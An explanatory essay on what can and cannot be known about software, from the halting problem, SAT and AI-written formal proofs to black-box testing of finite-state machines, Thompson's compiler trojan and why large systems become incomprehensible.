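Suppose a checker, H, can always correctly determine whether a program finishes on a given input. We can then write a program, C, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P finishes when given its own text as input. C loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". If we run C on its own text, "yes" means that C finishes, but C then loops forever. "No" means that C loops forever, but C then stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

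In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on the results a program computes and not on, say, the length of its text. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

Take the property of giving the output 0 for every input, and suppose we had a checker for it. To find out whether some program P finishes on an input x, we write a new program, Q, that first runs P on x and then outputs 0, whatever its own input. If P finishes, Q always outputs 0. If P never finishes, Q never outputs anything. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same trick works for other properties, with Q imitating some program that has the property after it has run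 P. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, Q imitates one that lacks it.)

Both theorems show that no checker can be right about every program. A checker can still be right about many programs and give no answer for the rest, just as the continuity prover gave none for quicksort. People can also still prove that particular programs finish.

These theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. We can in principle calculate whether a machine with finite memory halts, but for a real computer nobody could complete the calculation. A machine with n bits has at most 2^n states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and since its state determines what it does next, it will repeat the same cycle for ever. Anyone can therefore settle whether it halts by running it and counting the steps. This is practical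 for a machine with 20 bits, which has about a million states. But 300 bits, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, have about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Searching without trying everything

A computer can sometimes check all 2^n possibilities without going through them one by one. Engineers can translate many questions about programs into a problem called satisfiability, or SAT. They treat each bit as a true-or-false variable and write a formula that is true exactly when the program breaks its specification. A program called a solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the fault cannot occur. For the 16-bit counter of engine revolutions, the formula would be true if the count is not negative now but becomes negative after the next revolution, and a solver would find the one value that fits, 32,767.

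In the standard version, 3-SAT, each condition has three parts, as in (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d). A variable may appear in many conditions, and every condition must hold. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. If the hypothesis is true, some methods may still be faster than others, but the worst-case work for any of them grows at least exponentially with the number of variables.

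OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes at most

2^(C × n × log log n/√(log n))

steps for some constant C. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both come with computer-checked proofs.

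This changes almost nothing for anyone checking programs today, because the fraction shrinks so slowly. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to save work. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which turns each dead end into a new condition so that the search avoids similar ones. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

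The refutation matters more to theory. Researchers had assumed ETH, or a stronger version that is now also refuted, to show that many other problems have no fast algorithm. Those arguments now rest on a false premise, although their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm also doesn't lead to faster solutions for some well-known problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

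P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The new algorithm is far slower than that. A quick and practical method for SAT would let solvers search for faults in much larger programs than they can now. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

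### Predictions with no shortcut

You can sometimes use a formula to predict what a system will do, without simulating each step. For example, an engine running at 100 revolutions a minute will have turned 100t times after t minutes. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many simple systems have no such formula, so the only way to learn what they will do is to go through every step. He called this computational irreducibility.

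His best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour holds 1, the cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
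  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no visible pattern. Wolfram used experiments to support his claim that no shortcut exists for computing it, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could prove or disprove the claim.

Turing was right that someone with a machine's transition table and current state can calculate any number of steps ahead. But if the machine is irreducible, the calculation takes as much work as running the machine, and the prediction may arrive too late to be useful.

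Even so, we can easily prove some facts about every future row of Rule 30. A cell can become 1 only if it or one of its neighbours is already 1, so the pattern spreads by at most one cell on each side per step. After a million steps, every 1 must lie within a million cells of the start. We know this without simulating any steps, and proofs about programs work the same way.

### How to prove something about a program

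Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification. The revolution counter gives a small example once the programmer has capped it at 32,767.

1. The engineer writes the specification as a formula. Here it is that 0 ≤ count ≤ 32,767 at all times.
2. She defines exactly what each instruction does to the state. A revolution adds 1 to the count if it is below 32,767 and otherwise leaves it alone. For real software, this step requires a mathematical model of the programming language or the processor.
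3. She looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the specification itself will do. In a large program, finding invariants can be the hardest part of the work.
4. She proves the invariant. The count starts at 0, which is in range. Now suppose it is in range before some revolution. If it is below 32,767, adding 1 gives a number from 1 to 32,767. If it is exactly 32,767, it does not change. It is therefore in range afterwards as well.
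5. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic.

The argument has only two cases but covers every revolution for as long as the engine runs. If the engineer tries the same argument on the original counter, which has no cap, the fourth step fails at 32,767, so she learns where the fault is.

Because the proof covers every input, testers have no failure probability to estimate. The proof is consistent with Rice's theorem because it concerns one program, and the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. Programmers make such a proof easier by keeping the program simple.

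Butler and Finelli cautioned that experiments can determine which method produces better software, formal verification or voting between versions, only at low or moderate levels of reliability. For life-critical systems, the choice has to rest on reasoning, because nobody can run the experiment.

### From seL4 to proofs written by AI

For decades such proofs took too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, while the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of code. For CompCert, a verified compiler that translates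 C into machine instructions, the ratio is eight to one, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Work on seL4 has continued since, partly because engineers have to extend the proofs to each new type of processor. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, finished proving that on 64-bit Arm processors the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026).

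A proof checker can also verify the calculation that troubled Moor, the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines for the proof system Rocq in 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). People still cannot read every step of the calculation, but now they only have to trust a much simpler checker.

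Because the checker verifies every proof, it is also safe to let an unreliable author write them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that it does not matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Early users still had to supervise the models closely. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reported that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed him as a "project manager".

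By October 2026, AI models were proving facts about software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program exits normally in these cases, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

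There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could not have established this. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

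Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover an entire Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers.

Google DeepMind proved much richer properties of the messaging system Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) reported that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code of Signal's reference library. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs cover a small program that uses the library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled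 Signal Harness*, 2026).

The length of these proofs is a poor measure of how much each one guarantees. The 180 million lines for the open-source libraries mostly rule out crashes, whereas the 200,000 for seL4 show that the kernel does everything in its specification. The newer projects show that the labour of writing proofs, which took up much of those 20 person-years, is no longer the main obstacle.

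### Whether the specification is right

A valid proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something that matters. The capped counter's specification requires the count to stay in range, but not to be accurate. The counter will therefore always meet its specification, even though the average speed calculated from it eventually becomes wrong.

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it behaves correctly. A billing program can show one customer another customer's invoices without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to make those rules explicit before a proof can rule out the bugs.

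A specification can also require the wrong behavior. Engineers could have proved that Ariane 5's guidance software met its specification, and the rocket would still have broken up, because the specification required the shutdown.

Language models can write specifications too, but a proof checker cannot check whether these match what people want. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal logic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, although no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In one study the paper cites, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics that the computer accepted 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

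Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing what customers cannot do alone, but the studies they cite support them. In another of these studies, models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. One model, asked to describe a particular program, essentially reproduced the textbook version of its algorithm. A proof about such a description does not reliably establish anything about the program. Proofs about compiled code largely avoid this problem, because they start from the instructions the processor will execute.

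Proofs still depend on assumptions about everything around the instructions they cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a version of zlib, a compression library, that its developers had written and verified in the language Lean. The fuzzing exposed a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The proof rested on the assumption that the runtime worked correctly.

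For their Signal proofs, Chaudhuri and colleagues counted about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that have to be trusted, three times the length of seL4's entire C code. Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, because software has checked them, but people do have to judge whether the 26,000 lines describe the right properties and the real processor.

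## What can be learned about a machine from the outside

A proof about software starts from the program's source code or its compiled instructions. People who buy, inspect or regulate a machine often have neither. They can only supply inputs and watch the outputs, so for them the machine is a black box. In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out what they can still learn about it. He called his tests *gedanken-experiments*, or thought experiments, because he wanted to know what was possible in principle, not to propose practical methods.

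### Machines and experiments

Moore studied finite-state machines, which are discrete systems with a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. The software governor is one because its table gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. In Moore's version the output depends on the state alone, but the same theory applies.

In an experiment, a tester feeds inputs to the machine, records the outputs and draws a conclusion about its internal structure. She can fix all the inputs in advance or choose each one after seeing the previous output. If she has several identical copies, or can return the machine to its starting state, she can also try different input sequences from the same state.

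Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. No experiment can distinguish equivalent states, so a tester can recover at most the smallest machine with the same behaviour. This is enough to predict what the machine will do but not to repair it, because programs with very different code can behave identically.

### Every finite test leaves other possibilities

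*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. A coin unlocks it without any visible response, and pushing the bar shows whether it is locked. Suppose it also locks again after each person goes through.

| State | Insert a coin | Push the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | no response, becomes unlocked | bar holds, stays locked |
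| Unlocked | no response, stays unlocked | bar turns, becomes locked |

Suppose a tester runs as many experiments as she likes, the longest with N inputs, and every result fits this table. A different turnstile could contain the same mechanism plus a counter that leaves the bar unlocked for good after N inputs. It would give the same results. Longer tests do not solve the problem, because the counter could be set to a higher number.

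No algorithm can identify every machine if the number of states is unknown. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, a large share of such machines can still be identified. But the tester cannot tell from her results whether her machine is one of them.

### A test can erase what it was meant to find

Moore also showed that a tester who has the machine's complete table may still be unable to find out which state it started in. One example is a heater with three settings and two buttons, whose lamp flashes whenever the heater leaves its lowest or highest setting.

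| Setting | Press "down" | Press "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | stays low, no flash | goes to medium, flash |
| Medium | goes to low, no flash | goes to high, no flash |
| High | goes to medium, flash | stays high, no flash |

If the tester knows the heater is on one of two settings, she can find out which. Pressing "up", for instance, separates low from medium. But suppose it could be on any of the three. If she presses "down" and sees no flash, the heater was on low or medium and is now on low, so nothing she does afterwards can reveal which it was. Pressing "up" first confuses medium with high in the same way. No experiment on a single heater can therefore establish that it started on medium. If she had two identical heaters on the same setting, she could press "down" on one and "up" on the other, and if neither flashed she would know that both had been on medium.

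Finding the current state is easier. After pressing "down", the tester knows that the heater is now on medium if the lamp flashed and on low if it did not. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, for any machine with r distinguishable states and a known table, r(r − 1)/2 inputs are enough to find the state it ends up in.

An operator mostly needs to know a computer's current state, but someone investigating a failure needs to know its earlier state. Restarting a faulty computer puts it into a known state but may destroy the only evidence of what went wrong.

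A tester can identify the starting state of some machines, and it helps to choose each input based on earlier outputs. Lee and Yannakakis found in *Conformance Testing* that this method needs at most about n² inputs for such machines with n states, whereas a sequence fixed in advance may have to be exponentially long.

### Combination locks

Moore's third result concerns machines that are slow to identify even when the tester knows how many states they have. Suppose a keypad lock has ten keys and seven states. The lock is open in one state and shut in the other six, which differ only in how many correct keys someone has entered in a row, from zero to five. A correct key advances the lock by one state, a wrong key sends it back to the start, and nothing visible happens until it opens.

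The lock has seven states and a six-digit code, so there are a million possible sequences. Each failure rules out only the sequence just tried, so the tester may have to try them all. At one sequence a second, this would take nearly 12 days. An eighth state would add a digit to the code, and trying all ten million sequences would take 116 days. Yannakakis gives the general formula in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*. For a lock with n states and d inputs, the tester must try d^(n−1) sequences in the worst case.

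This lock is hard to test only because the tester cannot see which state it is in. It has so few states that three bits can store the current one, whereas the programs in the previous section had too many states to test.

Some software is designed to respond differently to particular inputs, such as a password check, or the code in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised an emissions test. Other software does this by accident, when a fault appears only after a particular series of steps. Random testing is a poor way to find such behaviour. Lee and Yannakakis warn that a random series of inputs can get "trapped" in one part of a machine if few inputs lead to the rest, and may then take exponential time to reach a fault.

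### Checking a machine against its specification

A tester who has a specification only has to check that a machine matches it, rather than discover how an unknown machine works. Engineers call this conformance testing. Lee and Yannakakis list the assumptions that make it possible. The specification must have no equivalent states, and every state must be reachable from every other. The machine must not change during the test, and it must have no more states than the specification. Without a limit on the number of states, the test may never reach the faulty part.

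Under these assumptions, a machine can go wrong only by giving the wrong output or moving to the wrong next state. To check one transition, the tester brings the machine to the right starting state, applies the input, and then applies further inputs to confirm which state it reached. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, does this for machines that can be reset. W is a set of input sequences that together distinguish all the states.

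For the turnstile, a single push is enough to distinguish the two states. After removing tests that merely repeat the beginning of a longer one, the W-method leaves three, each starting from a reset:

- push, push (the bar should hold both times)
- coin, coin, push (the bar should turn)
- coin, push, push (the bar should turn, then hold)

Any machine with at most two states that passes all three tests is equivalent to the specification. The checks on the final state are essential because the sequence push, coin, coin, push uses every transition in the table, yet a turnstile that failed to lock again after the last push would pass it.

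The length of a complete test depends on what else the tester can do. Lee and Yannakakis give these lengths for a machine with n states and d inputs, leaving out constant factors.

| What the tester has | Length of the test |
|---|---|
| A reset button that always works | d × n³ |
| An adaptive experiment that identifies any starting state | d × n³ |
| Neither | d × n³ + d′ × n⁴ × log n, where d′ is the smaller of d and n |

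The last figure is for a randomly generated test, which has a high probability of catching every faulty machine.

The first figure comes from counting the inputs needed to check every transition. A machine with d inputs and n states has d × n transitions. For each, the tester may need almost n sequences to confirm the final state, and each sequence takes up to about n inputs to reach the transition and about n more to check the result. Multiplying these and dropping the constant factor gives d × n³. With ten inputs and seven states, that is 3,430, far fewer than the million sequences needed to open an unknown lock. For "almost all" specifications, Yannakakis gives an even shorter length, d × n multiplied by a power of log n. But that result describes machines drawn at random, and people who design a lock do not choose its states that way.

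The amount of testing needed rises steeply if the machine may have extra states. Suppose a faulty turnstile stores a second coin and lets two people through. It has three states and passes all three tests above. To catch it, the tester must try coin, coin, push, push. The bar should hold on the second push, but it turns. Allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests from three to six, and allowing for two raises it to 12. With d inputs, k extra states multiply the amount of testing by d^k. With ten inputs, three extra states raise the figure from 3,430 to more than three million.

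It is hard to justify assuming that software has only a few extra states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that one more true-or-false variable can double the number of states. For a seven-state machine, this could add seven states, and with ten inputs, testing would then take ten million times as much work.

Frederick Hennie recognised the problem in 1964 and called for practical experiments in which "the number of states may increase appreciably". Vaandrager and Melse addressed it by changing the assumption about extra states. They allow any number of them, provided a tester can reach each one within k steps of a state she already visits in normal use. The number of such states can grow exponentially with k. Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method and several related methods already detect every fault in these larger machines, so existing tests detect more faults than engineers had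 realised. The result does not help with a fault hidden behind a long code, because the faulty state is then many steps away from normal use.

Even the basic test is too long for much real software. Lee and Yannakakis note that communication systems commonly combine a small number of named states with many variables, which gives hundreds of thousands of combinations. Engineers therefore usually settle for running each transition at least once, although a fault can still go undetected, as in the turnstile example.

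### Learning a machine without a specification

When a machine has no specification, an algorithm can sometimes construct one. In L*, a method Dana Angluin published in 1987, a learner works out an unknown machine with the help of a teacher who knows it. The learner can try any input sequence and see the result. It can also propose a complete machine, which the teacher either accepts or refutes with an input sequence on which the proposal is wrong.

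The learner keeps a table with a row for each input sequence it has tried, a column for each possible continuation, and the result in each entry. Two sequences must have led to different states if their rows differ, and the learner provisionally treats them as leading to the same state if their rows match. With the turnstile and the single continuation "push", the row for no input contains "holds" and the row for one coin contains "turns", so there are at least two states. The rows for two coins and for a coin followed by a push match rows already in the table, so the learner proposes a machine with two states. If the turnstile actually stores a second coin, the teacher can reply with the sequence coin, coin, push, push, and the learner adds a third state.

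*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that Angluin's algorithm is correct. The algorithm is also fast. For a machine with n states and d possible inputs, a later refinement called TTT needs about d × n² + n × log m experiments, where m is the length of the longest correction from the teacher. A version by Rivest and Schapire works on machines that can't be reset.

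The combination lock shows how much the learner depends on the teacher. Every short sequence leaves the lock shut, so the learner soon proposes a machine with one state that never opens. To correct it, the teacher has to supply the code. In practice there is no teacher, so researchers use conformance tests or random inputs instead, and finding the code again takes up to a million tries.

Even so, the method finds real faults. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, used it on web servers they did not control. TLS is the protocol that secures most connections to websites, and a server should accept its messages only in certain orders. They started with 7,337 domains whose owners invite security research, of which 5,851 accepted TLS connections. To check each proposed machine, they generated 42,000 random message sequences for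 each of its states, along with some chosen sequences.

The learning finished for 1,285 domains, or 22% of those that accepted connections, and most of the rest exceeded time limits of one to three days. The learned machines had between 4 and 39 states. Several of the theory's assumptions did not hold. Some sites split their traffic among servers running different software, so the same inputs can give different outputs. When results conflicted, the researchers repeated the sequence seven times and used the most common response. Closing the connection also did not always reset the server fully, because a server may store details that let a visitor resume an earlier session.

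On 11 domains, the learned machine accepted two opening messages, although the protocol allows only one. Manual tests then showed that the servers acted on both messages but left the first out of the record that the two sides later compare. An attacker could therefore insert a message without the visitor's software detecting it. Without access to the source code, the researchers traced the fault to a commercial product, Citrix NetScaler.

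A learned machine is always a hypothesis, and it covers only the inputs that the researchers included, which were at most 60 here. Adding more inputs makes learning slower. Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) study machines that also store data values. In *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning*, they report that learning speed often becomes a problem as the models grow.

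### What opening the box adds

Lee and Yannakakis describe the simplest way to see inside the machine, a status message that reports its current state. If the keypad lock displayed how many correct keys someone had entered, the tester could find the code one digit at a time. She would need at most ten tries for each of the six digits, or 60 in total instead of a million. Adding a seventh digit, and so an eighth state, would add at most ten tries instead of nine million.

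If a machine can report its current state in a status message, a conformance tester only has to follow a path through every transition and request the status at each state. The message may be faulty, so Lee and Yannakakis have the tester request it twice in a row once at each state, to check that the message is correct and that requesting it does not change the machine's state.

Most software offers a log, a record that the program writes as it runs. The log contains only what a programmer decided to record. A good log preserves earlier states that a test or a restart would erase. But if it omits a variable that affects what happens next, states that differ only in that variable will look the same. Writing the log also takes time, which can change the order of steps in programs that run together and make a fault disappear while someone is looking for it.

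Source code gives more information than any log because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. A tester with the source code of the keypad lock can read the unlocking code in it. She can also use the program's variables to work out an upper limit on the number of states, which outside experiments can never establish. That limit may be far too large for her to test every state, but she can look for the conditions that trigger unusual behaviour, or try to prove that there are none.

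### Whether the source code is what runs

An inspector who reads source code assumes that the compiler has translated it faithfully into machine instructions. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why this assumption can be wrong.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a second password, known to the attacker, into the program that checks passwords when users log in. The compiler translates every other program correctly. The second password doesn't appear in the login program's source code, so someone reading that code wouldn't find it. Someone who read the compiler's source code would still find the alteration.

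But a compiler is itself a program, and engineers normally use the existing version to translate the next one. The attacker can therefore make the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and insert both alterations whenever it translates itself. He can then delete them from the source code, and each new compiler will still get them from the old one, even though all the source code is clean.

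*Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson's description of compiler code that will "deliberately miscompile source whenever a particular pattern is matched". Someone could test the compiler on thousands of ordinary programs and find nothing wrong if none of them contained the pattern. Thompson concluded that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of such tricks.

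Ken Thompson had built a compiler with a hidden alteration. According to the notes in *Trusting Trust*, a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it translated itself, and a colleague noticed the growth. The engineers rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a more direct form of machine instructions, and so removed the alteration without knowing it was there.

Thompson showed that reading source code is not enough, but there are ways to check the compiler's translation. Proofs about compiled code, like those in the previous section, avoid the problem. Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed in his doctoral dissertation, takes less work. It requires the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from an independent origin.

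1. The inspector uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source. The resulting compiler contains different instructions from the suspect one, but should behave as the source specifies.
2. She uses this new compiler to translate the same source again.
3. She compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

An inspector can test a suspect compiler by compiling its source code with a second compiler, using the result to compile the source again, and comparing the final file with the suspect compiler. The two files should be identical if the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source and was made by a compiler built from that same source. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference unless the second compiler contained the same one, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler an inspector might choose. The second compiler can have other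 faults, as long as it translates this program correctly. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for alterations visible there.

The comparison works only if translating the same source always produces the same file. Often it does not, because the file may include the time of day or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer. Reproducible builds remove such differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file. Several people can then build a program separately and check that their files match the distributed one. This exposes tampering by the distributor, but not a corrupted compiler that they all use, so diverse double-compiling is still necessary.

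Both checks require the source code and a copy of the installed program. Makers of cars and household devices often release neither, so their customers can only test from the outside.

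## Why the people who build a system lose track of it

The programmers who build a system can read any line of its source code, but they often cannot predict what the whole system will do or change it with confidence. Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to such "incomprehensible programs", which he attributed mainly to how people work together over many years.

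### Programs that outlast their authors

Weizenbaum (1972) argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that teams build a very large system over many years, and by the time it comes into use, most of the original programmers have left or moved to other work, so no individual or small group understands how it works inside. He was thinking of systems that selected targets in the Vietnam War and ran war games at the Pentagon. He called them "enormous patchworks" of programming techniques that people had strung together until they worked.

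He thought that, as a result, organisations make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and that they cannot change those rules because a substantial change to a system nobody understands will probably stop it working. His everyday example was the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them, but nobody could replace them because too many people depended on them, and in his view such systems could only grow.

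Even a relatively small program can meet Weizenbaum's description. According to an essay in Eurozine, he later gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code. The average iPhone app was five times as long in 2013. Weizenbaum's test was whether one person could grasp the whole program, and almost no useful software passes it today. A more practical test, which many large programs do pass, is whether anyone can still change the program safely.

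The same essay quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, who pointed out in 1967 that programmers have to be precise about spelling and punctuation but can be vague about what their program will do. As a program grows, they lose track of how its parts interact and start running it to find out. Minsky also said that in a large project "There isn't any one programmer," in reply to the common claim that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do.

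### Rosenberg's three sources

Rosenberg traced incomprehensible systems to the programming process, complexity, and gradual change by many hands.

Managers set short deadlines to get systems running soon, and few projects outside universities allow enough time for careful design and full documentation. Many of the programmers move to other work once the system is running, so they are not there when problems appear. Large projects also divide the work so finely that a programmer may repeat one small task without learning how it fits into the whole system.

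Repairs make it harder for programmers to keep track of a system. While tracking down a difficult bug, they often discover that they should have organised the program differently. Reorganising it would be a lot of work, and tedious after the excitement of finding the bug, so they add a patch. The next person to read the code has to learn both the original design and the exception to it.

People usually cite complexity as their reason for buying computers, but Rosenberg argued that computers also create it. John Kemeny praised Dartmouth's computerised bookkeeping for keeping many thousands of accounts accurately, but admitted that it had produced so much information that people could no longer cope without the computer.

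The team responsible for a system and the data it uses can both change over time. Team members leave one at a time, until the team that maintains the system is no longer the team that designed it. A program that consults a constantly updated database may start behaving differently even though nobody has edited its code.

Rosenberg used examples and quotations from other writers to explain how programmers lose track of a system, but had no measurements of how often it happens.

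### MACSYMA, a large system that people could understand

Rosenberg and Weizenbaum both accepted that a very large system can remain understandable. Their main example was the calculus program MACSYMA, and they also cited DENDRAL, which identified chemical compounds. Both programs implement well-established theories, one mathematical and the other chemical.

Suppose a user asks for the integral of x cos x and the program answers x sin x + cos x. Differentiating the answer should give back the original expression:

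d/dx (x sin x + cos x) = sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x

The user has confirmed in one line that the answer is right, without knowing which of the program's many methods produced it. Weizenbaum wrote that, programming errors aside, someone who disputes such a result is disputing a specific mathematical theory, which anyone can look up. There is no comparable theory to consult when the output comes from a patchwork program.

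Most software has no such theory behind it. A payroll program follows tax law, union agreements and a company's habits, and no equation connects them. Its programmers need another way to limit how much they have to understand at once.

### Understanding one part by hiding the rest

Programmers usually keep track of a program by dividing it into modules, which different people can write and study separately. Parnas (1972) showed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the benefit depends on how the program is divided.

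His example is a program that indexes titles. It takes each title and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, so "Steam Engine Governors" also gives "Engine Governors Steam" and "Governors Steam Engine". The program then prints every version of every title in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

Most programmers would write one module to read the titles, one to make the shifted versions, one to sort them and one to print them. All four modules work directly on the same tables in memory, so whoever writes one must know exactly how those tables are arranged.

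Parnas instead started from the decisions that someone might later want to change, and designed each module to hide one of them from the rest. For example, only the storage module contains the details of how the titles are arranged in memory. Other modules can call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of title 40 without knowing where that letter is stored.

The table shows which modules programmers would have to rewrite if they changed their minds.

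| Decision they change | Modules divided by step | Modules divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the incoming titles | input | input |
| Keeping every title in memory | all of them | storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | all of them | storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted titles instead of full copies | shifting, sorting, printing | shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | sorting, printing | sorting |

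Parnas called this information hiding. Hiding a module's workings helps the people who build the system, because a programmer can understand the printing module completely without knowing how the other modules work. In the version divided by steps, she would first have to learn something about all of them.

Parnas noted that both versions of his example program might produce exactly the same machine instructions. The versions differ only in their source code and in how people divide up the work, so someone who has only the compiled program gets no benefit from the difference. Parnas based his claim about comprehensibility on his own judgement, and the example is small enough for one good programmer to write in a week or two. He also found a mistake in his own design. His description of the shifting module required it to deliver the shifted titles in a particular order. Nobody needed that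 order, and requiring it ruled out some simpler ways of writing the module.

### Surprises between the parts

Hiding a decision works if the module's description includes everything that other modules depend on. Suppose programmers change the sorting module so that it sorts the list when the printing module first requests a line. It still meets its description, which covers only the lines and their order. But with a million titles, the first line now takes ten seconds to arrive, and the printer disconnects after five seconds without data. The programmers couldn't find this problem by reading either module alone.

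Faults caused by interactions between parts get harder to find as a system grows, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. People outside the project wrote many of the modules. The Eurozine essay observes that even the simplest program relies on more of other people's code than its own, and that this code runs on hardware most programmers never examine.

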